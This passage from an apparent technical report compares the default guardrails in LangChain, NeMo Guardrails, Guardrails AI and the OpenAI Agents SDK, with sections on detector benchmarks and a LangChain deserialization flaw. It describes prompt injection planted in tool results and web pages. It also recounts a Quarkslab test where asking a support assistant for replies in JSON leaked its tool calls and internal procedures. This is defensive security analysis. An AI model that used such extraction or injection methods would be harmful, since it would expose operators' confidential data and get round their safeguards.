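`PIIMiddleware` (PII stands for personally identifiable information) detects email addresses, credit card numbers, IP addresses, web addresses and MAC addresses (identifiers for network devices). It applies the Luhn check to card numbers, a calculation on the digits that rules out most numbers that only look like card numbers. Each copy handles one type of data, so a developer adds it twice to cover both emails and cards.

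The developer also chooses what happens to a match. By default, the component replaces it with a label such as `[REDACTED_EMAIL]`. It can instead hide all but the last few digits, replace the match with a hash that is always the same for the same value, or stop with an error.

The built-in types don't include names, postal addresses or phone numbers, although a complaint about a broken lamp is likely to contain all three. A developer can supply a pattern or a function to detect other types, which works well for phone numbers but badly for names because they have no fixed format.

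The component's default scope is also narrow, covering the user's messages but not the model's replies or tool results. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* shows this for Python, and LangChain documents the same default for JavaScript. The component hides an email address that a customer types into a ticket, but if `look_up_order` returns a record containing one, the model receives the address and can repeat it in its reply. For the retailer, this is probably the more serious leak, because the address could belong to another customer.

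LangChain's documentation makes the gap easy to overlook. Its page on agents describes guardrails as applying rules before tool results reach the model, and refers readers to `PIIMiddleware`. That middleware checks tool results only if the developer sets `apply_to_tool_results=True`. The sample code in the guardrail guide gives an agent a customer-service tool and an email tool, then adds `PIIMiddleware` three times, each time to check only user input.

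There are reasons for not checking everything. An agent that removes every email address from its replies can't confirm where it sent a receipt. Even the input check can cause trouble if the retailer looks up orders by email address, because the model has only a label to pass to the tool. An older JavaScript component, described in LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware*, avoided this by restoring the real value before the tool ran, but LangChain has since deprecated it. Its page also warned that personal data might remain in saved conversations, logs, tool calls and the final reply, a list that the current guide lacks.

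### Human approval

With LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the application developer lists the tools that need approval, and any tool left off the list is "auto-approved by default". The library does not detect dangerous tools itself, even from a name like `delete_database`.

A list of tool names can go out of date. Suppose the retailer requires approval for `issue_refund`. If a colleague later renames the function `refund_order`, or adds another called `issue_store_credit`, the new name isn't on the list and the agent can use the tool without approval. The guardrail guide's example could lead to a similar mistake. It gives the agent `send_email_tool` but requires approval for `send_email`. LangChain's *Overview* explains that the entry has to match the tool's registered name, which in Python usually comes from the function name. The example works only if `send_email_tool` is registered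 as `send_email`, and the guide's example doesn't show the tool's definition.

When the agent pauses, an employee can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it or respond in the tool's place. The pause requires a checkpointer, a component that saves the conversation while the agent waits. The guide's example of combining several guardrails includes an approval step but no checkpointer. LangChain's hosted server supplies a checkpointer automatically, but developers running the agent themselves have to add their own.

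Conditional approval can let a payment through after a reviewer has rejected it. A developer can write a rule that decides which calls need review, and LangChain runs that rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review, the tool runs "and the reviewer's answer is ignored, even a reject". Suppose the retailer reviews refunds only after the day's total passes $5,000. The agent pauses late in the evening, and an employee rejects the refund the next morning, when the total is back at zero. The rule no longer requires review, so the customer gets the money. LangChain documents this behavior and tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call, but it would be safer if a rejection always stopped the tool.

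By default, this component pauses an agent once when it proposes several sensitive calls, and the employee's decisions have to be in the same order as the calls. LangChain plans to make a separate pause for each call the default from the next major release, and already recommends this for new agents. With separate pauses, if an employee's software sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the other tools may run while still appearing to wait, and sending the decisions again would run those tools twice. A refund tool therefore needs its own protection against duplicate payments, such as the key that Mellafe Zuvic's tool requires.

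### Which checkpoints stay open

Suppose the retailer adds the personal-data component for emails and cards, keeps the default scope, and requires approval for `issue_refund`. This covers the two components in the guide and takes about ten lines of code.

| Checkpoint | What the library now does | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Removes emails and card numbers | Abuse and injected instructions |
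| Retrieved text | Nothing | Planted instructions and personal data |
| Model output | Nothing | Other customers' details and offensive text |
| Tool arguments | Shows an employee the proposed refund | Lookups of another customer's order |
| Tool results | Nothing | Personal data and planted instructions |
| Human approval | Pauses before `issue_refund` | Every other tool |

The approval step protects the money reasonably well if the employee compares each refund with the records. But a customer who types someone else's order number may get that person's details, because `look_up_order` runs without approval and nothing checks the result or the reply. Turning on the other two scopes would remove emails and card numbers, but not the name or delivery address. Limiting the agent to the current customer's data, as *Design Patterns* suggests, would be a better fix.

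Neither component checks for prompt injection, although the guide lists detecting and blocking it among the common uses of guardrails. Developers have to write that check themselves or connect one from a toolkit such as NeMo Guardrails.

LangChain also has a newer ready-made middleware, `AutoModeMiddleware`, which is still in beta. Before each call to a tool the developer has listed, a model estimates the probability that the call is risky or that the user did not authorise it, and the middleware blocks the call if the probability is 0.5 or higher. This could stop some refunds caused by prompt injection without needing an employee to step in. But the check relies on another model's judgement, and that model has no access to the retailer's accounts unless the developer supplies it. Unlisted tools again run unchecked.

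Two other items on that list have defaults that affect safety. The shell tool, which lets an agent run commands, has full access to the computer by default, whereas AutoGen's comparable default was a Docker container. LangChain recommends this default only for trusted environments where the agent is already isolated. The tool doesn't yet support human approval.

When a provider's model refuses a request, LangChain normally treats the refusal as a successful answer. The other item lets a developer turn the refusal into an error and have the library send the same request to a different model. This helps when a model refuses a harmless ticket, but a harmful request also goes through if any model on the list accepts it. That weakens the only layer of protection the developer gets by default.

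### Where guardrails appear in the documentation

The experiments on Android developers suggest that sample code matters more than advice elsewhere in the documentation. In May 2026, LangChain's *Quickstart* showed a basic weather agent in ten versions, one for each model provider, and a more advanced research agent. None of the examples used middleware. The page covered prompts, tools, memory and monitoring, and its only warning box was about the cost of sending the full text of *The Great Gatsby* to a model. The next steps it listed were managing memory and deploying to production.

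The research agent, which the page presented as "real-world", had a tool that fetched any web address and put the text into the model's prompt, so an instruction planted on a web page could reach the model unfiltered. The tool used Python's `urlopen`, which also opens local files when given an address beginning with `file:`. This hardly matters on a developer's laptop, but in a public application someone could try to make the agent read files on the server. A list of permitted sites would have added only two or three lines to the sample.

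The quickstart also recommended giving AI coding assistants access to LangChain's documentation. If assistants follow the examples there, a check missing from an example could also be missing from programs whose developers never opened the page.

LangChain's general page on agents lists guardrails fifth among six areas that middleware supports, and human approval sixth. It gives a good reason for using guardrails: "Some policies can't live in a prompt". The guardrails guide adds that fixed rules may miss subtle violations, while checks by a model are slower and cost more.

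The guide says less about the weaknesses of its own samples. One sample rejects tickets containing "hack", "exploit" or "malware". Because it matches parts of words, it would also reject a ticket about a hacksaw. It checks only the first message in the conversation, so if the agent keeps the history, a banned word in a later message gets through. Another sample asks a model whether the final reply is safe and replaces the reply if the model's answer contains "UNSAFE". If the model returns anything else, such as an apology that it can't judge, the original reply goes out. These are teaching examples that a careful developer would improve, but many developers paste such code unchanged.

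The documentation is good evidence of what LangChain shows beginners, but not of how many of them later find the guardrail guide.

### When the user reads the text before the check

Many chat applications stream replies, displaying text while the model is still producing it. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that a guardrail can read a user's complete message before deciding, but has to judge a streamed reply from an unfinished part of it. Existing text-based guardrails for streaming commonly look for the earliest point at which the reply has become unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues propose predicting whether the reply will become unsafe instead.

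A check at `after_agent` runs even later, once the reply is complete. In a streaming application, the sample that replaces unsafe replies may change only the saved copy, after the user has read the original. The guide doesn't mention this next to the sample, although LangChain does give a similar warning for its refusal middleware, that text produced before a refusal can reach the user first.

Simple pattern matching can also fail on streamed text. A model might send a card number as "5105-1051-" followed by "0510-5100", and neither piece looks like a card number on its own. From version 1.3.2, if the developer sets `apply_to_output=True`, LangChain holds back the last 128 characters of the text, adds each new piece as it arrives and searches the combination before releasing more. It does the same for streamed tool arguments and tool results. In earlier versions, the output check did not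 redact the stream, so customers could see personal data even when the developer had turned the check on.

Card numbers and nearly all email addresses fit easily within the 128-character limit. The start of a longer match can still leak, and LangChain tells developers to keep their own patterns below the limit. Web addresses, a built-in type, can also exceed it, and long ones may contain private access codes.

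Holding back 128 characters delays the text by about 20 words, which few users would notice. But it doesn't help with checks that depend on meaning, since nobody can tell from 20 words whether a reply gives dangerous advice further down. For those, the safest choice is to withhold the reply until the check has finished. The wait would be short for a refund agent, which writes short messages, but more annoying in an application that writes long reports.

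### The Quarkslab case

An incident from November 2026 shows the risk of relying on a system prompt without checking the application's output. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a client's customer-support assistant, which was built on LangChain and not yet in public use. The assistant had instructions not to discuss its own workings. The testers made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129, which asked about the assistant in various ways, all failed.

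They then stopped asking about the assistant and asked for its answers in JSON. The first leak came on attempt 131. The assistant went on to disclose its tool calls and their arguments, internal procedures for support staff, and the output of its safety classifier, but never the system prompt. As El Yadini explains, this kind of guardrail "reads the question, not the answer", and a request for a format didn't look like a forbidden question.

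To protect the client's confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a replica built for a fictional health insurer. The replica uses GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, because Quarkslab didn't know which model its client used. The demonstration therefore shows how the leak works, but not how often the attack would succeed against a current model.

El Yadini concludes that LangChain was not at fault and that filtering the output is the only lasting fix. A good argument supports the first conclusion. In the replica, the developer's own web service passed the model's text to the user unchanged. LangChain had no way to determine that a document about claims was for staff only, and it already provided hooks where the developer could have checked the reply.

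LangChain could still have checked replies by default. It can identify its own tool calls and has access to what each tool returned, so it could compare an outgoing reply with that material and block long copied passages. This would probably have caught the raw output in El Yadini's demonstration. The personal-data component would have missed it, even with every scope turned on, because its patterns don't match internal procedures or tool names.

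Copying from tools is hard to block because it is often what the application is for. The refund agent has to repeat the order number and the product's name, and many developers use LangChain to get JSON from a model. A filter strict enough to stop the leak would interrupt some of these applications, and their developers would switch it off, as some PyTorch users did with the safe loading of models. A narrower default could work better. It would block only the library's internal records of tool calls in replies to users, which few applications need to display. An attacker might then try to get around the block by asking the model to summarise or translate the records.

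The weakness applies to output filters in general, which makes El Yadini's second conclusion too strong. If the search tool returns only documents that the customer is allowed to read, the others never enter the model's prompt, and no choice of format or wording will extract them. Output filtering is a useful second layer for information that the model needs but the customer isn't allowed to read.

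### What LangChain counts as the developer's responsibility

Under LangChain's policies, the application developer is responsible for this kind of failure. The security policy recommends limiting the agent's permissions, combining several protections, and assuming that a model may use its access in any way the permissions allow. Like LlamaIndex's notes on SQL, it also recommends read-only database access and sandboxing. Following this advice would prevent more damage than the personal-data component would.

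LangChain is more explicit in its vulnerability reporting rules on the disclosure platform Intigriti, where it states that frameworks "are not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs". It accepts a report involving prompt injection only if the injection exploits a flaw in the library's own code. For example, a report would qualify if an injection made the library itself run an attacker's program, but not if a malicious ticket caused an unauthorised refund. LangChain also excludes flaws in the developer's own code.

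This boundary is reasonable for refund rules, which LangChain can't write. It also saves the maintainers from sorting through reports that a model said something strange. By early December 2026 they had accepted 25 of the 190 reports submitted, so they were already getting many unsuitable ones.

Two of the exclusions are harder to defend as safety policy. LangChain excludes examples and starter projects because they are not part of the framework's code, so the code beginners are most likely to copy gets less outside scrutiny than the code they import. It also excludes flaws that occur only in non-default configurations, and every guardrail in LangChain is one. The program does cover settings that developers commonly use, so popular guardrails may still be in scope, but researchers can't be sure. If LangChain turned a guardrail on by default, a bypass caused by a flaw in the guardrail's code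 would clearly be in scope, and the maintainers would be responsible for a check that is mainly the developer's concern while it remains optional.

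## NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and the OpenAI Agents SDK: adding checks from a toolkit

Developers who don't want to write their own checks can add an open-source toolkit such as NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA, or Guardrails AI, from a company of the same name. The OpenAI Agents SDK is an orchestration library with its own guardrail system. All three let the developer choose the checks. They differ in what happens when a check finds a problem and in whether the model can start before the check finishes.

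### NeMo Guardrails: rails in a configuration file

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* divides the checks in NeMo Guardrails, called rails, into five kinds. The right-hand column applies them to the furniture retailer's refund agent.

| Rail | When it runs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | When a message arrives | Block abuse or an obvious injection |
| Dialog | Once the toolkit has classified what the user wants | Send legal complaints to an employee |
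| Retrieval | After a document search | Mask personal data in the passages |
| Execution | Before and after the program runs an action | Check the refund amount |
| Output | After the model writes a reply | Replace offensive text |

The developer lists the rails in `config.yml`. Only listed rails are active, so installing the package doesn't add any checks by itself. One common input rail, `self check input`, puts the user's message into a prompt and asks a model whether to block it, yes or no. If the developer lists this rail but forgets to write its prompt, the toolkit raises an error when it loads the configuration, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, which is safer than silently skipping the check.

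By default, the input rails finish before the main model starts, and the output rails run after it has answered. When a rail blocks a ticket, the customer gets a predefined message, though the developer can have the toolkit raise an exception instead. If a call to a model fails, the default response is ["Internal server error"], so a self-check that can't reach its model should stop the reply.

Waiting for the input rails makes every reply slower. NVIDIA offers an experimental mode, off by default, that starts the input rails and the main model together and holds the answer until the rails have finished. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of an application's requests are unsafe. The other 98% get answers sooner, and the developer pays for some text that the toolkit throws away.

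### NeMo's middleware for LangChain

NVIDIA also supplies middleware that attaches these rails to LangChain's hooks before and after each model call. Once the developer adds the middleware and a configuration, it checks both input and output by default. The refund agent calls its model three times, to look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer, so the middleware runs three input checks and three output checks. If each check is also a model call, the agent makes nine model calls instead of three.

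None of the six checks covers the refund. NVIDIA's guide to the LangChain middleware explains that the rails check only a message's text, while the order number and amount are in a separate field for tool calls. Tool results also bypass the input rails, so instructions planted in the delivery notes reach the model unscreened. NVIDIA suggests output rails as a backup, but the final reply comes after the refund has been paid. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes NeMo rails that validate tool calls and tool results, but the middleware runs only the input and output rails.

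The sample configuration may also break the agent. A message that contains a tool call often has no text, and the `self check output` rail can wrongly flag the empty text as a violation. NVIDIA warns about this near the bottom of the page, but the sample higher up uses this rail for an agent with a tool. A developer who copies the sample could find that the agent fails to look up an order. NVIDIA suggests turning off the output rails as a workaround, but acknowledges that this also removes their protection.

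### Guardrails AI: record the problem and carry on

Guardrails AI calls its checks validators, and developers install each one separately from an online hub. The developer attaches a validator to a `Guard` object, which passes the text to the validator and takes the action the developer has chosen if the text fails the check.

The default `on_fail` action is `noop`, meaning no operation. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* demonstrates it on a sentence containing a name and an email address. The validator detects both, the toolkit logs the failure, and the program gets the sentence back unchanged. The sample then prints "guarded just fine". A program that doesn't check the `validation_passed` field would show the customer the personal data even though the validator had detected it.

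Developers can misread this default more easily than an empty list of guardrails, because they have installed a check and seen it run. The default is still useful because logging lets a company count false alarms on real messages before it blocks anyone.

The alternatives are more protective. With `fix`, the same validator replaces the name with `<PERSON>` and the address with `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`. With `reask`, the toolkit sends the model a description of the error and requests a new answer. With `refrain`, it returns nothing. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends `exception`, which raises an error, for more complex applications. Of the built-in actions, only `noop` and `exception` support streaming, so a chat application that streams its replies can't use `fix` to mask an address.

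These validators check the model's answer after it arrives. To check the user's message before the model call, the developer adds `on="messages"`. The toolkit retries automatically when a model call fails, but its error guide doesn't cover a validator that crashes.

### The OpenAI Agents SDK: checks that run alongside the model

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a guardrail is a function the developer writes, often one that calls a small model. An agent has no guardrails until the developer adds some. If the function reports a problem, the SDK throws an error and halts the run, and the developer's code determines what the user sees.

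The OpenAI Agents SDK runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent by default, to save time. According to its documentation, the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail triggers. If the retailer's check takes several seconds, the agent might look up the order and issue the refund before the check finishes, and stopping the run wouldn't reverse the payment. NeMo's parallel mode avoids this by withholding the model's response, including any tool calls, until the input rails have finished.

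Developers can make the agent wait for a guardrail to finish by setting `runInParallel` to `false`. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high. Its sample code includes the setting, so developers who copy it get the safer behavior instead of the faster default they would get by writing a guardrail from scratch.

Copying example code can also introduce mistakes. An example in the SDK's documentation is meant to stop people from using a customer-support agent for maths homework, but its test is reversed and triggers when the message is not homework. The agent would therefore do the homework and turn away customers who need support. *Guardrails and human review* has the correct version.

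Input guardrails run only on the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only on the agent that gives the final answer. If a reception agent hands tickets to a refund agent, an input guardrail on the refund agent never runs. Tool guardrails run on every call to the functions they are attached to, but don't cover built-in tools such as the shell. OpenAI advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect", which for the retailer means next to `issue_refund`.

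OpenAI also publishes OpenAI Guardrails, a separate package of ready-made checks that works with the SDK. According to OpenAI's documentation from October 2025, if one of these checks fails to run, the program by default continues as if the check had found nothing. A misspelled model name in the configuration could therefore disable a guardrail without stopping the application. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a system that stops in a safe state. Developers have to opt in to a strict mode that raises an error instead.

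| | NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active after installation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| When a check finds a problem | Sends a fixed refusal | Logs it and returns the text unchanged | Halts the run with an error |
| When a check can't run | Returns an error message if a model call fails | Not covered in the guide to errors | Continues, with the separate OpenAI Guardrails package |
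| Timing of input checks | Before the model | Before the model, if the developer asks for them | Alongside the model |

### How well the detectors work

A toolkit can run a check at the right moment and still depend on a poor detector. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, compared nine products on a set of prompts, about a third of them malicious and some deliberately ambiguous. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt as malicious, and LLM Guard, a toolkit from the security company Protect AI, flagged none. Services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

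Wavestone tested every product in a configuration as close to the default as possible. But NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI have no default check, so their results depend heavily on which rails and validators the testers selected. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a quick setup can be useless than that the two toolkits themselves are useless.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 downloadable prompt-injection detectors more carefully. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a model. The results of those calls were harmless by construction, so any alarm they triggered was a false alarm. Liu then planted instructions in the data and counted how many each detector caught.

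The τ-bench tasks come from a retailer and an airline, so they are similar to the refund agent's tasks. The first two columns below use each detector's default threshold, and the last two use a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Harmless τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked | τ-bench injections caught | AgentDojo injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
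| PIGuard | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 67.7% | 15.2% | 72.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 82.2% |

ProtectAI v2 would have made the agent almost unusable, though it flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails and 0.5% of web pages. Tool results look different from prose, and a detector trained on prose can flag them by mistake. PIGuard, for instance, classified the message "Password updated." as an injection with very high confidence.

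Published scores are a poor guide to this. PIGuard was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA, another benchmark, and caught 95.1% of injections, but its training data included more than 1,000 examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. Horizon-Labs was trained on structured tool results with planted instructions, the kind of text an agent's detector has to read.

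Liu fixed the attacks in advance. An attacker who adapts to a particular detector would get past it more often, so the detection rates are upper limits. Adaptive attackers don't affect the false-alarm rates, but real tool results are messier than simulated ones. Liu also left out commercial services, which may perform differently.

Adding documents to a prompt can also change a detector's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025; RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation) tested five models that classify text as safe or unsafe: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Each model judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five related Wikipedia passages. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

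The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, from 3% to 24% depending on the model. In 72% of those changes, a correct verdict became wrong. The models also judged replies to the requests, with and without the passages, and 8.4% of those verdicts changed. The researchers labeled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused much of the effect, and randomly chosen passages caused it too. She and her colleagues suspect that encyclopedic text makes the whole prompt seem safe. Consistent with this, the passages reduced false alarms on 1,569 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Telling the guard models to ignore the documents helped only a little, and so did giving the larger GPT-oss model more time to reason.

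The retailer can avoid most of this problem for user input by checking the ticket before the program adds anything to it. NeMo's input rails do this when they run before retrieval. A developer who checks the finished prompt instead, to be more thorough, may get a worse answer. The documents still need their own check for planted instructions. The remedy for output is less clear, because a guardrail that checks an answer against the retailer's returns policy has to read the policy. The study covers only five models and one collection of documents, and newer guard models may be more consistent.

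### A hypothetical case: 100,000 messages

Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary messages | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are for actual attacks. The detector is accurate on each kind of message, but there are 999 ordinary messages for every attack, so even a small error rate on ordinary messages produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

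Both assumed rates are plausible for existing detectors. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on one set of harmless prompts of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. If a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate still caught 95% of attacks, the retailer would get about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be right. That combination is doubtful, though. The best model in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compared 14 models on 79,331 samples of harmful content, caught 84%.

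False alarms also add up over an agent's task, because a false alarm at any one of several checks can block it. In Liu's test, an older ProtectAI detector flagged 3.5% of harmless AgentDojo results but blocked 12.4% of the tasks.

At the prices Wavestone lists, checking 100,000 messages of 1,000 characters each would cost only about $15 with Amazon's service and $38 with Microsoft's. But reviewing the 2,093 alarms would take an employee about 70 hours at two minutes each. If the program blocks flagged messages instead, 1,998 customers don't get help.

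Latency depends on the type of check. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median latency of 14 milliseconds for its own small guard model, which no customer would notice. A check that prompts a large model takes much longer, and the refund agent with NeMo's middleware would wait for six such checks.

This probably helps explain why maintainers leave detectors off. LangChain's maintainers don't know how many attacks an application gets or how much a false alarm harms its owner. A default detector would also have to send every customer's message to an outside service or run a model on the developer's machine, which requires large extra packages. Even NVIDIA no longer bundles those packages with NeMo Guardrails, so developers who want a local classifier that needs them have to install them separately. And if a library blocked 2% of legitimate messages after an upgrade, its users would complain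 immediately, while few would notice the attacks it had stopped.

The argument is weaker against a default that only logs alarms, or one that asks for confirmation before a refund and otherwise lets the conversation continue. It doesn't apply to exact rules, such as a check that compares a refund with what the customer paid. That check doesn't have a 2% error rate, and it would stop an excessive refund even if the attack was one of the five that the detector missed.

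### Fixes from one source, and malware too

A toolkit saves developers from writing the same checks repeatedly, and everyone who upgrades gets the maintainers' corrections. Version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails, for example, fixed several cases in which a check appeared to have worked when it hadn't, mistakes that few retailers would have found in their own code. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the toolkit had treated some unreadable answers from its content-safety models as passes. One of its web services had also returned a passing result when the requested checks could not run.

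The same fixes show that a toolkit can give false assurance. Until the upgrade, a developer could have configured everything correctly and seen passing results while some messages had no protection. Similarly, if a Guardrails AI user keeps `noop`, problems are detected and logged, but customers still receive the faulty output. A company in either situation could report having "guardrails in place".

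A toolkit is also one more package that an attacker can compromise. On May 11, 2026, someone published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, on PyPI. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), the package stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) scores the incident 9.6 out of 10 for severity and reports that researchers spotted the package within about two hours and PyPI then quarantined it. The security company Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub token.

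The maintainers found no evidence that user data had leaked through their own systems. They still told anyone who had installed the version to treat the computer as compromised and replace every password and key on it. For an LLM application, those would typically include the key for the model provider and perhaps one for the payment service. Rapid7, another security company, lists 0.10.2 as a safe upgrade.

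Developers who had set their installation to stay on an older version avoided the malware, but those whose systems downloaded the latest release that evening may have received it. Staying on an old version, however, means missing fixes like NVIDIA's. Waiting a few days before installing a new release would have avoided this attack and delayed fixes only briefly.

### Which toolkits still have maintainers

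LLM Guard was a popular toolkit of ready-made scanners for personal data, leaked passwords, prompt injection and toxic language. Its owner, Protect AI, became part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and development slowed. The GitHub repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben for Grepture, which sells a replacement. Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, an entry updated in October 2026, confirms that the toolkit and its detection models no longer have maintainers, and dates the last release to May 2025.

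Developers can still install LLM Guard, and nothing in a running application would show them that it has been abandoned. An old formatting library may work for years, but a detector that nobody retrains will miss more as attackers change their wording and companies introduce new formats for passwords and keys. Flaws in the toolkit, or in the many packages it relies on, will also go unfixed.

Ben recommends moving such checks to a gateway, a server between the application and the model provider. Grepture sells one, but the argument has some merit because a gateway checks everything that passes through it, including calls that a developer forgot to wrap in a library's checks. Another option is LLM Guard Rails, a community copy whose maintainers say they are actively developing it and list security fixes. Anyone adopting it has to decide whether to trust a new group of people with every message.

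NeMo Guardrails is in much better shape. It has regular releases, and its current version is 0.24.1. Guardrails AI is harder to judge. beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated tracker's page from October, classifies the project as "stalling" and dates its latest change to August 26. A quiet month or two is normal for a mature library, and the tracker bases its label partly on a single week's activity. But one of the toolkit's releases in May contained malware, so the retailer would want to know who is still watching the repository before relying on it.

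## LangChain Core and Langflow: changing an unsafe default after wide adoption

An unsafe default gets harder to change as more programs come to depend on it. LangChain Core, the package of basic components that LangChain's other packages build on, changed three such defaults in December 2025 because of a critical flaw. Langflow, a visual builder for LLM workflows, changed its default in October 2026. Until then, anyone who could reach a Langflow server with the standard settings could log in as its administrator, and attackers had been exploiting this since at least July.

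### How saved data could become an object

A running program keeps its data in objects. For example, a message in the refund agent's conversation is an object with a sender and a text. To store the conversation in a file or database, the program has to serialize it, which means writing each object out as plain data. Deserialization turns that data back into objects, as PyTorch's `torch.load` does for saved models.

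LangChain Core saves objects with the functions `dumps` and `dumpd` and restores them with `load` and `loads`. Much of what it saves is ordinary data, such as an order number or a customer's name, which should come back unchanged. LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved key, `lc`, which the loading functions use to identify what to rebuild as an object.

LangChain's advisory on the flaw CVE-2025-68664, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), explains that the saving functions did not escape outside data containing this key. Escaping changes or wraps such data so that a program doesn't mistake it for its own markings, as Semantic Kernel does with HTML encoding. If a stranger got the key into a field that the refund agent saved, the agent could later restore that field as a genuine LangChain object.

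An attacker could exploit the flaw without access to the saved files, most commonly through extra fields in the model's response, which a prompt injection can influence. The advisory lists 12 affected uses of LangChain, including message histories, caches and an older way of streaming replies. Some of these serialize data internally, so a developer could be vulnerable without calling `dumps`. Loading only files the application itself had saved didn't prevent the attack either, though many developers would have thought it safe.

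A forged object could pull secrets from the application's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It could also be one of LangChain's own components, some of which open files or network connections as soon as they are created. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. That score mainly reflects the risk of stolen secrets, since the flaw is rated high for loss of confidentiality, low for tampering and zero for disruption. LangChain's earlier code-execution flaws gave attackers more control, because they could run any program they liked.

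### What changed in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5

LangChain published the advisory on December 23, 2025. It fixed the flaw in LangChain Core 0.3.81 for the older line of versions and in 1.2.5 for the newer one. The saving functions now wrap any plain data containing the reserved key in a special marker, and the loading functions remove it, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68664*. This part of the fix requires no work from developers.

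The maintainers also made `load` and `loads` stricter by default, which did break some programs.

| | Old default | New default | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Read from environment variables | Not read | Programs that relied on the automatic lookup |
| Objects | Any serializable class in LangChain's trusted packages | Only classes on a list | Custom classes missing from the list |
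| Jinja2 templates | Allowed | Blocked | Saved prompts that use Jinja2 |

The old default for secrets let users save a connection to a model without saving its secret key. The saved connection contained the name of an environment variable instead, and `load` looked up the key. But `load` also did this when an attacker had supplied the name. Jinja2 is a templating language whose templates can run Python code, so restoring a template from an untrusted file is also dangerous.

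These stricter defaults are useful even though the escaping now works. A conversation that the refund agent saved before the upgrade may still contain a forged object, because changing the saving functions doesn't correct existing files. With the new default, `load` won't give that object any secrets from the environment. The same limit would reduce the damage if someone found another gap in the escaping.

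Developers can loosen each restriction separately. They can add a custom class to the list, set `secrets_from_env=True`, or turn off the template check with `init_validator=None`, which the advisory recommends only for trusted data. A developer who needs one custom class can therefore add it without turning the secrets lookup back on.

The advisory says most users don't need to change anything, but it contradicts itself about what the new list contains. One passage says the list includes only LangChain Core objects, while another says connections to outside models, such as `ChatOpenAI`, will still load without changes. A developer who saves such connections would have had to test the upgrade to find out whether they still load.

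LangChain put these breaking changes into patch releases, the small updates that normally only fix bugs. PyTorch had been more cautious with `torch.load`, warning users before it changed the default. LangChain's approach could suddenly break a program, but it also gave the safer defaults to developers who accept small updates automatically. That was a reasonable choice because a critical flaw was about to become public.

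### Why Langflow logged everyone in

Langflow is an application rather than a library. In a web browser, a user places boxes for the prompt, the model and the tools on a canvas and connects them into a "flow". The furniture retailer could build its refund agent this way with little or no code, and Langflow would run the flow on a server and store the keys it needs. Users can also add components written in Python, so anyone with a full account can, by design, run code on the server. The server's security therefore depends heavily on the login.

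The setting `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` bypasses the login. When it is on, every visitor becomes a superuser, an administrator with full rights, without entering a password.

Langflow's *Sign up and Sign in*, from the 2024 documentation, explains that with automatic login on, Langflow worked as it had before version 0.5. The default therefore spared existing users from setting up passwords. It was also convenient on a personal laptop, where nobody else can normally reach the program, but on a cloud server with a public address it gave every visitor the same rights as the owner.

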